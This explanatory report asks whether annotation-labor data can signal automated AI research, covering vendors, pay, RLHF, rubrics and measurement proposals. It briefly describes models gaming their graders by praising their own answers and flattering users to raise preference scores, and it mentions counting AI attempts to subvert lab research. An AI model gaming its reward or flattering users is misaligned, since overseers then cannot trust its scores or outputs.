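# Can annotation labor market data reveal when AI research becomes automated?

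## What do data annotators do, and who pays them?

Data annotators are people who produce, grade or check the examples that companies use to train or test AI models. The biggest buyers of this work are AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train frontier AI models. Labs mostly buy it from data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit annotators and sell what they produce. Nobody publishes good figures on the spending. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) collected rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that put it above $10 billion for 2025, with the vast majority coming from about five companies.

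Data annotation predates chatbots. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an early crowdsourcing site, let researchers pay thousands of people pennies to label pictures of dogs and cats, and the resulting datasets helped prove in the early 2010s that machine learning worked. The push for self-driving cars then brought business to a new set of vendors, including Scale AI, whose workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. After ChatGPT appeared, labs needed people who could judge a paragraph of medical advice or write working code, so vendors looked for doctors and engineers. The older work continued, and Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told Dzieza and Field that the new kinds of training data were almost complementary to the old ones.

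### The work itself

Labeling, the oldest kind of annotation, means attaching a description to a piece of raw data. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 annotators. One of them, a former online tutor named Ernest, listened to minute-long clips of conversation at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. He assumed the clips would help a chatbot talk more naturally, but he had no way to check.

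Other annotators write example answers. Katya, a former content marketer whom Dzieza followed through several Mercor projects, joined hundreds of people inventing prompts that someone might give a chatbot and writing the ideal reply to each, which the industry often calls a "golden output". Each task took several hours. Labs use these pairs for supervised fine-tuning, in which they take a model that has already learned to predict text from a large amount of writing and train it further to imitate the answers. The answers range from full legal analyses by lawyers to plain summaries that need no credentials, according to Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors.

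Ranking is less demanding work, in which the annotator sees two outputs side by side and says which is better. Kirn Gill II, who does this for Google through the vendor Telus, described the job in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company. Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the two sets of results by page quality and by how well they meet the user's needs. For chatbots, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt.

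Labs use annotators' rankings of chatbot answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A lab first trains a second model, the reward model, on these rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well. A lab can therefore use one human judgment many times, because the reward model scores answers that no person reads.

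Preferences are a crude signal, though, because flattering users can raise a model's score and is easier than checking facts. Code provides a better signal because a computer can test whether it works by running it, and models trained against such tests improved quickly. Legal briefs and marketing plans can't be tested this way, so labs began paying professionals to write criteria for grading them.

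A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, that a model or person uses to grade an answer. Dzieza and Field describe one from a medical benchmark released by OpenAI, for a question about an unresponsive neighbor. An answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and there are 16 further criteria. People who write rubrics said a single one could easily take ten hours or more. Labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for one training run, according to people in the industry. If ten hours were typical, an order of 50,000 would take half a million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 250 people.

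Rubrics often accompany reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model acts, receives an automatic score and learns from it. Some environments are copies of commercial software, such as a food-delivery app. Mercor also runs what it calls world-building projects, in which a team of consultants or bankers role-plays a company with its own email accounts, calendars and chat. For example, a team might produce a hundred or more documents while playing a mining firm that is deciding whether to enter the data-center business. A second team then creates tasks set in this imaginary firm, looks for ones that a current model fails, and writes the rubrics and golden outputs for them.

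The last kind of work is testing finished models. Some testers do red-teaming, which means provoking a model with hostile or misleading prompts to see whether it produces something false or harmful. Others write benchmarks. For the first version of APEX, a Mercor benchmark of professional work, about 100 experts developed 200 cases in banking, consulting, law and medicine. Each case would take a professional one to eight hours, and the cases have an average of 29 grading criteria. Test results also influence which training data labs buy, because a bad result shows where a model is weak. Scale sells evaluations partly in the hope that customers will then buy the missing data from it.

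### From the lab's budget to the worker's account

Suppose a lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry. It signs a contract with a vendor (the largest such contracts are worth eight figures), and the vendor advertises for chemists. At Mercor, applicants do a 20-minute video interview with an AI. Those who succeed must pass identity and background checks and sign an agreement covering confidentiality and intellectual property. Many projects also require time-tracking software. The chemist logs hours, and the vendor pays for them through a service such as Stripe and bills the lab at a higher rate.

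Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor's customers spend, according to Sacra's *Mercor*, an investor profile of the company. Contrary Research put average expert pay there at $85 an hour in October 2025. By those figures, a lab pays roughly $120 to $140 for an hour of work that earns the chemist $85, and Mercor keeps the difference for recruiting, management and profit.

Some vendors hire annotators through other firms. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google projects, employs some of them directly and gets the rest from at least seven staffing firms, so there can be three contracts between a rater and Google. When raters campaigned for better conditions in 2023, Google told NPR that its suppliers managed all terms of the raters' employment, including pay and benefits.

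Workers often do not know who the customer is. Projects run under codenames, managers refer only to "the client", and confidentiality agreements bar anyone who works out the client's identity from telling even a colleague. Labs guard the details of their training methods, and an order for 10,000 organic chemistry rubrics would reveal something about them. Secrecy also keeps wages low. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that annotators cannot demand what they are worth if they cannot prove what they have done. The same agreements mean that outsiders studying the market seldom find the lab named in a job advertisement.

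Annotation companies' customers are not always AI labs. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. But in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced that the company was now offering the same services to ordinary companies that want to test AI agents or adapt open models to their own business. As that part of Mercor's work grows, its hiring will reflect the labs' needs less closely.

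Projects stop without warning because labs buy data in batches. The chemists work until they have filled a batch, and then the vendor pauses the project while the lab trains on the data and measures the effect. The lab may then order more, ask for something slightly different, take its next order to a cheaper vendor, or find that it has enough. If new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor's price allowed for, the vendor cuts pay or presses people to hurry. Vendors get little notice themselves. A senior employee at one told Dzieza that a purchase can fall through after a thousand people have trained for it.

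Independent contractors cost a vendor almost nothing while they wait, so vendors recruit more than they need. Of the 160 US workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. Mercor's own totals also suggest short, irregular hours. The company pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or just over an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour. The two figures come from different years, so the result is only approximate, but it shows that hours could rise or fall a lot while the number of annotators on the books stayed the same.

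### Who the annotators are

A generalist annotator needs no specialist credentials and does tasks such as rating chatbot answers. An expert annotator, such as a lawyer, doctor or engineer, is hired for professional or academic knowledge. The distinction depends more on the job than the person. For example, one of the graphic designers in Dzieza's article, a woman in her 50s with a long career behind her, was doing generalist work when she tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour alongside some 5,000 others.

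Pay differs widely between the two groups. The union survey found a median of $15 an hour, though it recruited through social media and worker networks and so may not represent the whole workforce. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported that expert platforms were advertising $100 an hour or more in November 2026. Pay also varies among experts. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* (gadallon) collected Mercor listings that offered physicians $200 an hour and biologists with doctorates $60 to $80, and the company has paid poets $150, according to *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler).

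Annotators also differ in their employment status. Labs have long employed some in-house, and these annotators count in the lab's headcount and draw a salary between batches of work. Many others are employees of a vendor. In the union survey, 36% of respondents were full-time employees, 45% were part-time employees, and 19% were independent contractors, who in the US have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment benefits. The contractors' median pay was $20.50 an hour, so contracting is common well below the expert tier. It is the normal arrangement on the expert platforms. Mercor, for example, has a little over 400 employees, not counting the tens of thousands of people who produce its data. A lab's headcount falls when it dismisses in-house annotators, but if it drops a vendor's project, the contractors may just find no tasks on their dashboards.

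The tiers used to split more clearly by country. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, vendors such as Scale AI hired people in poorer countries for fairly simple labeling early in the chatbot boom, and Mercor was among the first to pay large sums to skilled professionals in the US. Dzieza (2023) opens with a typical worker from the first group, a 30-year-old graduate in Nairobi whose first job out of college was annotation. But in 2025 India was the largest source of Mercor's experts, ahead of the US. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language specialist in Portugal says that work for the platform Outlier paid roughly the bare minimum wage, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that the poor conditions familiar from the Global South are also widespread in American data work. A fall in US postings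 could therefore mean that the work has moved to another country.

### From job postings to automated research

AI research automation is the use of AI to do the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. Synthetic data are training examples or grades produced by a model rather than a person. A self-improving pipeline is a training process in which models generate and grade the material that trains them or their successors, with little human input.

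By these definitions, RLHF has always used some synthetic data, because its reward model produces grades in place of people. A pipeline with hardly any human work left even at its start would be new. Payroll records might not show exactly when that happened, because some of what labs buy as human work already comes from models. Vendors forbid annotators to use AI and screen for it, but one retail expert told Dzieza that when her time allowance for a task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the tracking software and asked chatbots to help her write prompts that would defeat a chatbot.

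In hiring data, a project that ended because models improved would look the same as one that ended for another reason. The same article describes one project that ended without explanation and one that ended because of better models. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later without giving a reason. She may have lost the work to a change of plan or a cheaper bid. A linguist on another project lost his work because models had caught up with him. He had written rubrics steadily for a year when, late in 2025, the models began to find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He went from three or four usable rubrics a week to one at best, his colleagues slowed down in the same way, and the project ended.

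To learn about AI research from such data, an outsider has to answer two questions. The first is whether changes in annotators' hiring, pay and layoffs show that models now produce and grade the training material that people used to. The second is whether a lab's ability to train its models with little human data implies that AI is also doing the work of the lab's researchers.

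## Why would annotation jobs say anything about automated AI research?

The best evidence about AI research automation is inside the labs, and outsiders see only what the labs publish. A lab can count the experiments its AI agents run, measure how much of its code they write, and note which problems its researchers hand over to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that labs are better placed than anyone else to see the early signs, and recommends that they track such figures.

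Labs disclose little about how far they have automated their research, and what they do disclose is hard to interpret. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes these disclosures as patchy and voluntary. It reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, for people from labs, government, academia and civil society. Labs have little reason to spend money collecting some of this information, and they may not want rivals to know how they use their own models in research. They may also choose figures that appeal to investors, which could make research look more automated than it is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that a lab could also understate its automation for fear of government intervention. An outsider who suspects that a lab's figures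 are biased therefore can't be sure whether they overstate or understate automation.

This matters because AI research could speed up greatly in secret. The workshop's participants disagreed about how likely that was, but most thought it possible. The public might notice little until the resulting systems were used outside the lab.

Annotation is one of the few parts of AI development that happens partly in public. Vendors have to advertise for annotators, and annotators talk to each other and to journalists. Demand for their work could also shift quickly when labs change how they train models. A lab can stop ordering a kind of data it no longer needs, but it may keep employing researchers long after AI has taken over much of their work.

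### Proposals for measuring research automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, ranging from tests of how well models perform research tasks to counts of incidents in which an AI tried to subvert a lab's research. They think the metrics work best in combination because none is perfect. The two closest to annotation are the number of researchers a lab employs and the share of its research budget spent on computing power.

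The headcount metric covers the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team and how widely their performance varies. It excludes people who build products on top of finished models, as well as business, legal and marketing staff. If a few researchers with AI assistance can do most of the work, a lab may need fewer researchers. Headcount is one of only two metrics that Chan and colleagues suggest third parties start estimating from public sources, such as LinkedIn.

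But headcount can change for other reasons, such as funding cycles, the state of the labor market or a new strategy. It can also rise as AI automates more of the work. Suppose a researcher used to spend four days a week writing code and one day deciding what to try next. If AI writes the code, the researcher can test several times as many ideas, and each additional researcher becomes more valuable to the lab. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that headcount could stay high, or even grow, as long as research depends on something only people can do. Headcount might fall only when automation is almost complete.

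The budget metric, which they call the capital share of AI R&D spending, has a simple formula:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

Compute's share of a lab's total spending, which also includes labor and all other costs, should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do, because the lab then pays for more compute and less labor. Labs already have the figures in their accounts. But the share also rises when a lab trains bigger models, wastes compute or has to pay a higher price for it.

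Automating most of a lab's annotation could raise its capital share less than buying more compute would. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on compute for research, $1.5 billion on research staff and $500 million on human data, which makes its capital share 80%. If models took over most of the data work and saved the lab $400 million, the share would rise to about 83%. If the lab instead doubled its compute spending to train a larger model, and people went on doing all the same work, the share would rise to about 89%.

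The formula also doesn't track money after it leaves the lab. It counts a payment to a data vendor as a single cost, although most of that payment becomes somebody's pay. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure that would address this, the network-adjusted capital share. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines it as the share of each dollar spent on a good that goes to capital rather than labor across the whole supply chain. It would count annotators' pay as labor, but also the pay of chip designers and data-center electricians, so annotators would be a small part of the total.

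Toner and colleagues list several signs that could show how far automation has progressed inside a lab. One is how the lab divides its research spending among staff, AI tools and agents, synthetic data, data collection and compute. If a lab moved money from data collection to synthetic data, its accounts would show almost exactly what outsiders hope to learn from annotators' jobs. Another sign is whom the lab hires and lays off. For example, a lab that laid off junior research engineers and hired research scientists might expect AI to take over engineering soon but not the choice of experiments.

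In their workshop report, Toner and colleagues call such signs trailing indicators, which change after the thing they measure. If automation came quickly, AI could sideline a lab's employees before the lab changed whom it hired and fired. The report marks researchers' own impressions as both especially valuable and especially easy to collect, but gives neither mark to spending or hiring. Toner and colleagues add that employment patterns outside AI companies could provide some evidence, though they call it a more indirect signal.

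A third proposal starts with a list of the tasks that make up AI research. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published the list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations that economists use to study automation, but it is too vague about AI researchers to be useful here. For example, one of the tasks it lists for the nearest occupation is to analyze problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list has over sixty more specific tasks in six categories. One group of tasks involves watching training runs, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them.

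Epoch AI's staff rated each task from 0 to 5. A 0 means AI adds nothing. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads most of the work and reviews everything, and at 3 it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising and approving the result, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list based on what people do now would miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research and put 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026.

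These proposals are all about a lab's own researchers, research tasks and budget. They don't show that when a vendor hires a contractor to grade chemistry answers, this indicates what work the lab's researchers are doing. Extending the proposals to annotators requires a separate argument.

### From annotators' jobs to the lab's research

The argument has two steps. The first goes from the labor market to the training pipeline, and depends on two premises:

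1. When annotators' hiring or pay falls, labs are buying fewer hours of human work.
2. Labs are buying fewer hours because models now produce or grade the material instead.

The second step goes from the pipeline to research, and depends on one more:

3. Either producing and grading training material is a large part of AI research, or models that can do it can also do most of the rest.

If all three are true, a fall in annotation work shows that AI is doing much of a lab's research. Any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

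The number of annotation jobs is only a rough measure of the hours labs pay for, because vendors recruit more people than they need and some of their customers aren't labs. Better data can reduce this problem. Someone with access to vendors' invoices could add up the hours that labs paid for.

Even the invoices wouldn't show why a lab bought less. Companies that build reinforcement learning environments often can't see how labs use them, according to Epoch AI. One founder it asked thought it would be hard to say whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to generate examples of tasks done well for a model to imitate. A lab might order fewer environments because its own models now build them. An employee of a frontier AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could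 have made himself. But a lab might also order fewer because it is short of money, or because it has learned to get more training out of each one, with people still building them all. The vendor would see the same drop in orders in each case.

The premise linking data work to research is the hardest to check. Toner and colleagues include data collection in their definition of AI R&D, and list building simulated environments and generating datasets as typical tasks of research engineers. By that definition, a lab that automates annotation has already automated part of its research, and the important question is how large that part is.

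Older evidence suggests that AI researchers saw data work as a small part of automating their research. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight AI researchers about their work and how AI might automate it. All eight expected coding and debugging to drive automation over the following five years. Only two named data generation or curation as promising to automate, and they said less about these tasks. The sample is small, and labs have since begun to buy rubrics and environments in bulk, so researchers might give data more weight today. But the interviews give no reason to think that an AI able to replace annotators would have automated most of a researcher's job.

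The other possibility is that both kinds of work depend on the same abilities. A model that can tell a good legal brief from a bad one might also be able to tell a promising experiment from a waste of compute. As some evidence for this, Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. However, choosing between two ideas that somebody else has written down is much closer to an annotator's job than to running a research program, which also requires deciding what the problem is and noticing when none of the ideas are good.

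### Two labs that would mislead an outsider

Suppose a lab automates grading but still relies on people to come up with research ideas. Its models apply rubrics and compare answers well enough to replace human graders, so it cancels contracts that employed thousands of annotators. Job postings fall and some vendors lay off staff, but the lab's researchers still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. An outsider who followed the argument above would correctly infer that the lab had automated part of its pipeline, but would wrongly conclude that it had automated its research.

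This lab would get faster, but perhaps not by much. Toner and colleagues describe one view of automation that borrows Amdahl's law from computer science. When a process has several parts, speeding up one of them helps less and less, because the others still take as long as before. Suppose that producing and grading data takes up 10% of the time in a typical research project. If models did this work instantly, the project would take 90% as long, so the lab could finish about 11% more projects a year. If data took up 30% of the time, the gain would be about 43%. These percentages are invented, but even the larger gain is far from the explosive growth that people worry automated research could bring.

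Toner and colleagues consider it conceivable that a lab could automate its research and still buy expert judgments. A lab can easily collect data on AI research because its own staff produce it every day, but it has no such supply of data about medicine, law or farming. They call what is missing "last-mile" data, meaning information about a particular real-world task that a model may need before it can do the task well. As an example, they mention OpenAI engineers who worked directly with farmers in Iowa in a collaboration with John Deere, the tractor maker. Even a lab that had completely automated its own research could therefore still have to pay doctors and lawyers to make its models useful in hospitals and courts.

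An outsider watching the second lab would see steady or even growing hiring, since a lab that makes progress faster may want to enter more industries at once. The biggest change might not show up in hiring at all. Chan and colleagues note that research could be mostly automated and still depend on one human activity, such as setting its overall direction. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing their metrics, and it would change annotators' jobs even less, because annotators don't set research directions.

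Both labs are plausible, so the total number of annotation jobs is weak evidence about research. It would help to know which annotators were losing work. If lawyers stop getting tasks, that may only show that models have improved at law or at grading legal answers. If vendors hired many machine-learning engineers to design research tasks, then stopped while still hiring lawyers, that would be more direct evidence about AI research. But labs can collect data on research tasks from their own staff, so much of it may never pass through a vendor.

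### Does continued buying show that automation is far off?

Labs still pay many human experts, and some people see this as evidence that the labs themselves don't expect automation soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives the best-known version of this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observes that a supply chain of companies now builds environments to teach models how to navigate a web browser or use Excel to build financial models. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close, since people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might need.

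Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks benchmark progress partly reflects billions of dollars paid to people with PhDs and medical degrees for questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. Millidge lengthened his forecasts slightly as a result. He argues that if frontier models need so much carefully designed material, they still lack the core ability to learn that a truly general AI would have.

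Patel finds it very implausible that labs need all this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which could then discover a better way for models to learn. That researcher would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, without being able to learn as well as a child. He also thinks this plan doesn't fit what labs are buying, since a model doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills to do the work of a leading researcher like OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. If labs pay for those skills anyway, they presumably expect that future models won't be able to learn them on their own.

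Patel also considers the objection that, even if a model could learn on the job, training it once would be cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers. But he thinks that most jobs depend on skills and knowledge specific to one company, and that models have no reliable and efficient way to acquire them.

Two months later, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why labs build environments for individual programs such as Slack if models will soon learn on the fly. Amodei replied that Anthropic was not trying to teach its models every possible skill. He compared reinforcement learning with the early days of language models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to do things nobody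 had trained it to do, such as continuing a pattern in a list of house prices. He thinks a wide enough range of environments will have the same effect, so a PowerPoint task is useful even to a lab that doesn't care about PowerPoint.

Amodei was speaking only for Anthropic, and he has an interest in investors believing him. He agreed with Patel that models need far more data than people do, and called this a genuine puzzle, though one that probably doesn't matter. Models train on far more words than any person ever sees. The two men disagree about whether training on enough different tasks makes up for needing so much data.

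A simpler explanation for the buying, whoever is right about generalization, is that data a lab orders today can improve a model it sells within months. OpenAI has announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if its managers were certain of success, they would want products that worked well in 2027. Better environments also seem to be worth the money. A post published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, attributes a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025 to labs getting better ones. Labs that stopped buying because they expected automation in two years would risk falling behind before it arrived.

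Events since Patel's essay also make it hard to treat labs' continued buying of human expertise as a sign that research remains manual. Makers of foundation models were still Mercor's main customers in the first half of 2026. By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI led about a quarter of its research work. Labs were buying human expertise while automating research, much like the second of the two imaginary labs, although Anthropic's research was still far from fully automatic.

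Patel's argument is stronger as a claim about learning. Toner and colleagues single out sample efficiency, or how well a system learns a new task from limited data, as one of the main things experts disagree about. If an automated lab's models learned efficiently and didn't need slow real-world trial and error, they could learn to work in medicine or law with little help, and the lab would need few experts in any field. If its models learned inefficiently, the lab would keep hiring experts in one field after another, however automated its research became.

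Patel and Amodei's disagreement should therefore show up in what labs buy. If broad training leads to general ability, each new skill should take less human work than the one before. If it doesn't, labs will have to pay for a new set of examples for each new skill. If orders for expert work fell in many fields at once while models kept improving in all of them, Patel's own reasoning would support the opposite conclusion, because labs would have stopped paying for training that their models no longer needed.

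## Which parts of annotation can AI take over, and which still need people?

AI can already do part of almost every annotation job. How much of a job it can take over depends mainly on how much effort it takes to check the result, which is why code is easier to automate than legal work.

A useful measure is human hours per unit, the annotator time that goes into one unit of usable training data. Models can sharply reduce this time without eliminating it.

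### Comparing answers

RLHF originally relied on people to compare answers. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that gives some of this work to a model. Researchers wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and a model used it to choose between two answers, for instance by picking the less harmful one. A reward model then learned from these choices. Annotators still judged helpfulness, and Anthropic combined their labels with the AI labels for harmlessness, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

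AI feedback soon proved useful for more than making models harmless. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study in which people compared a model trained on human feedback with one trained on AI feedback. Participants had no significant preference between the two for summaries or helpful conversation, and rated the AI-trained model more harmless.

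A later experiment found that how well AI labels work depends heavily on the task. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o relabel two public sets of human preferences, one about conversations with an AI assistant and one about summaries. They trained models on each set of labels and had another AI judge how often the trained models' answers beat those of the starting model. On summaries, AI labels gave a win rate of 59.2%, almost as high as the 60.2% from human labels. On conversations, human labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, but AI labels gave only 49.2%, which means training on them did not improve the model.

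The best results came from combining AI and human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then looked for pairs where it scored the answer GPT-4o had chosen only slightly higher than the other answer, or lower. GPT-4o's labels were most likely to be wrong for these pairs, so they had people label some of them, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. With people labeling 6% of the conversation pairs and AI labeling the rest, the win rate rose to 58.1%, higher than with human labels for every pair. They think this was because their method also filtered out noisy labels.

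Human judgments also vary in quality, depending on what annotators have to work with. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company Skywork, tested ways to remove bad examples from public preference data before training a reward model on it. Filtering by language models raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. But in a second test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those with detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants added 3.2. The company still calls the AI-assisted work human annotation because a person makes the final decision.

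Both experiments used models that are now old, and current ones would probably leave less for people to correct. But labs still pay for this kind of work. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI has contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to improve its models.

### Checking answers with a program

A program can now check a model's solution to a math problem by comparing the final number with a known answer, where an annotator might once have read the solution and marked it right or wrong. A program can also run the model's code against tests. Training then rewards the solutions that pass. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) say in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that this changed how researchers think about training, and they give the example of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. DeepSeek used only rewards of this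 kind and skipped fine-tuning on example answers, so it needed neither golden outputs nor human rankings for that stage of training.

For some subjects, a program can also supply the problems and correct answers that people would otherwise have to write. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 environments for tasks such as multiplication, sorting and finding the shortest path through a network. A program that generates a multiplication problem can also compute the answer, so it can produce as many problems as training needs. If a programmer spent ten hours writing such a program and it produced 100,000 problems, each problem would take about a third of a second of human time.

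Working tests are harder to write for realistic tasks. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks with automatic tests. A check of 138 of its tasks found real problems in 59.4%, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about data vendors in China and the US. A bad test can reject working code or accept broken code, and a model that trains on it learns from incorrect feedback. Finding such errors takes someone who understands the task.

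In an example from Huxiu, an AI that enters invoices into an expense system has succeeded if the amounts and dates match. A program can check many other office tasks only in part. Suppose a manager tells an AI only that he would like to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks it to arrange the trip. A program can confirm that the AI sent an email and booked a train, but it can't easily check whether the trip suited the manager and the person he went to meet, so vendors ask experts to break the task down into criteria.

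### Grading answers with a rubric

With a rubric, an expert no longer has to read every answer. The expert writes the criteria once, and a model checks each answer against them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces this method back to the model judges that researchers first used to compare answers. Each criterion has a weight, and if all the weights are positive, the score is:

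score = total weight of the criteria the answer meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an answer that missed only the major one would score 6 out of 9, or 0.67.

Grading this way costs very little. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria, using one of Google's Gemini models as the grader. The small model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts in each of 50 training steps, so Gemini graded 12,800 answers, for about $12. A person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 200 hours. But the trained model's average score on other prompts rose only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.795, and even that may overstate the improvement, because the researchers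 also used those prompts to pick the best version of the model.

Rubrics also make model graders more accurate. For *iRULER* (2026), two university writing tutors and a model scored the same essays. The model's total scores agreed with the tutors' at 0.76 without a rubric and 0.88 with one, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Model graders do worse on specialist material. Rezaei and colleagues had people grade several answers to each of 1,000 prompts, half general and half about science and mathematics, and tested how well various models reproduced the grades. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a grader scores a criterion that an answer meets higher than one it doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The models averaged 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the science and mathematics prompts.

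A model can also learn to fool its grader during training. Rezaei and colleagues describe models that learned to praise their own answers, for instance by saying that the advice they were about to give was the most relevant, and this often fooled the graders. An expert who writes a rubric before training is unlikely to anticipate this, so the researchers had another model compare answers during training and add criteria to the human-written rubric. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, from 46.4% to 55.0%. Models can therefore improve an expert's rubric, even if they can't write an equally good one from scratch.

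### Writing the rubric

Labs would need far fewer experts if models could also write the rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, tested this by having OpenAI's o3-mini write new rubrics for prompts that already had human-written ones. About 1,500 of the prompts were general, and nearly 1,900 were in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. They then trained copies of one small model on each kind of rubric. The human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. On the expert prompts, the model's score rose from 33.6 to 39.2 with the experts' rubrics and to 37.1 with o3-mini's, which is a little over 60% of the improvement the experts' rubrics produced.

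Some of the gap may come from the measurement. The score shows how well an answer meets human-written criteria, which favors a model trained on such criteria. On GPQA, a separate test of difficult science questions with known answers, the model trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored slightly higher, at 36.6% against 36.2% for the one trained on human-written rubrics. Scale AI sells human-written rubrics, so it benefits if people think those are better.

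Even with more elaborate methods and a newer model, AI-written rubrics still rank answers differently from experts' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues at the data vendor Handshake AI had GPT-5.1 write five rubrics for each task and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. Their system then wrote deliberately bad answers, added criteria to catch those that still scored well, and removed misleading criteria. They ranked the same eight answers with the finished rubric and with an expert's rubric. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.43, up from 0.36 for the first drafts. They recommend that experts always review such rubrics, and they say this still saves an enormous amount of time compared with writing them from scratch.

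A correlation of 1 may not be a sensible target, since experts' rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one set of chemistry tasks because some criteria were vague. They also found that human experts' example answers in a medical benchmark didn't score highly on its own rubrics. But other comparisons also favor people. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers and found a substantial gap between human-written and model-written ones. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that models captured some of the general intent of medical rubrics but missed criteria based on clinical knowledge.

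Rubrics are hard for AI to write partly because the writer has to decide what matters, and a model may have no way of knowing what an expert would choose. In one collection of students' short answers, described in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), the human-written rubric was based on how many scientific questions an answer contained and whether they varied, while the AI-written one rewarded depth of understanding. Both standards are reasonable, but only the first matches what the teachers wanted. An expert can supply some of this information without writing the whole rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models wrote more accurate rubrics when they could see a reference answer.

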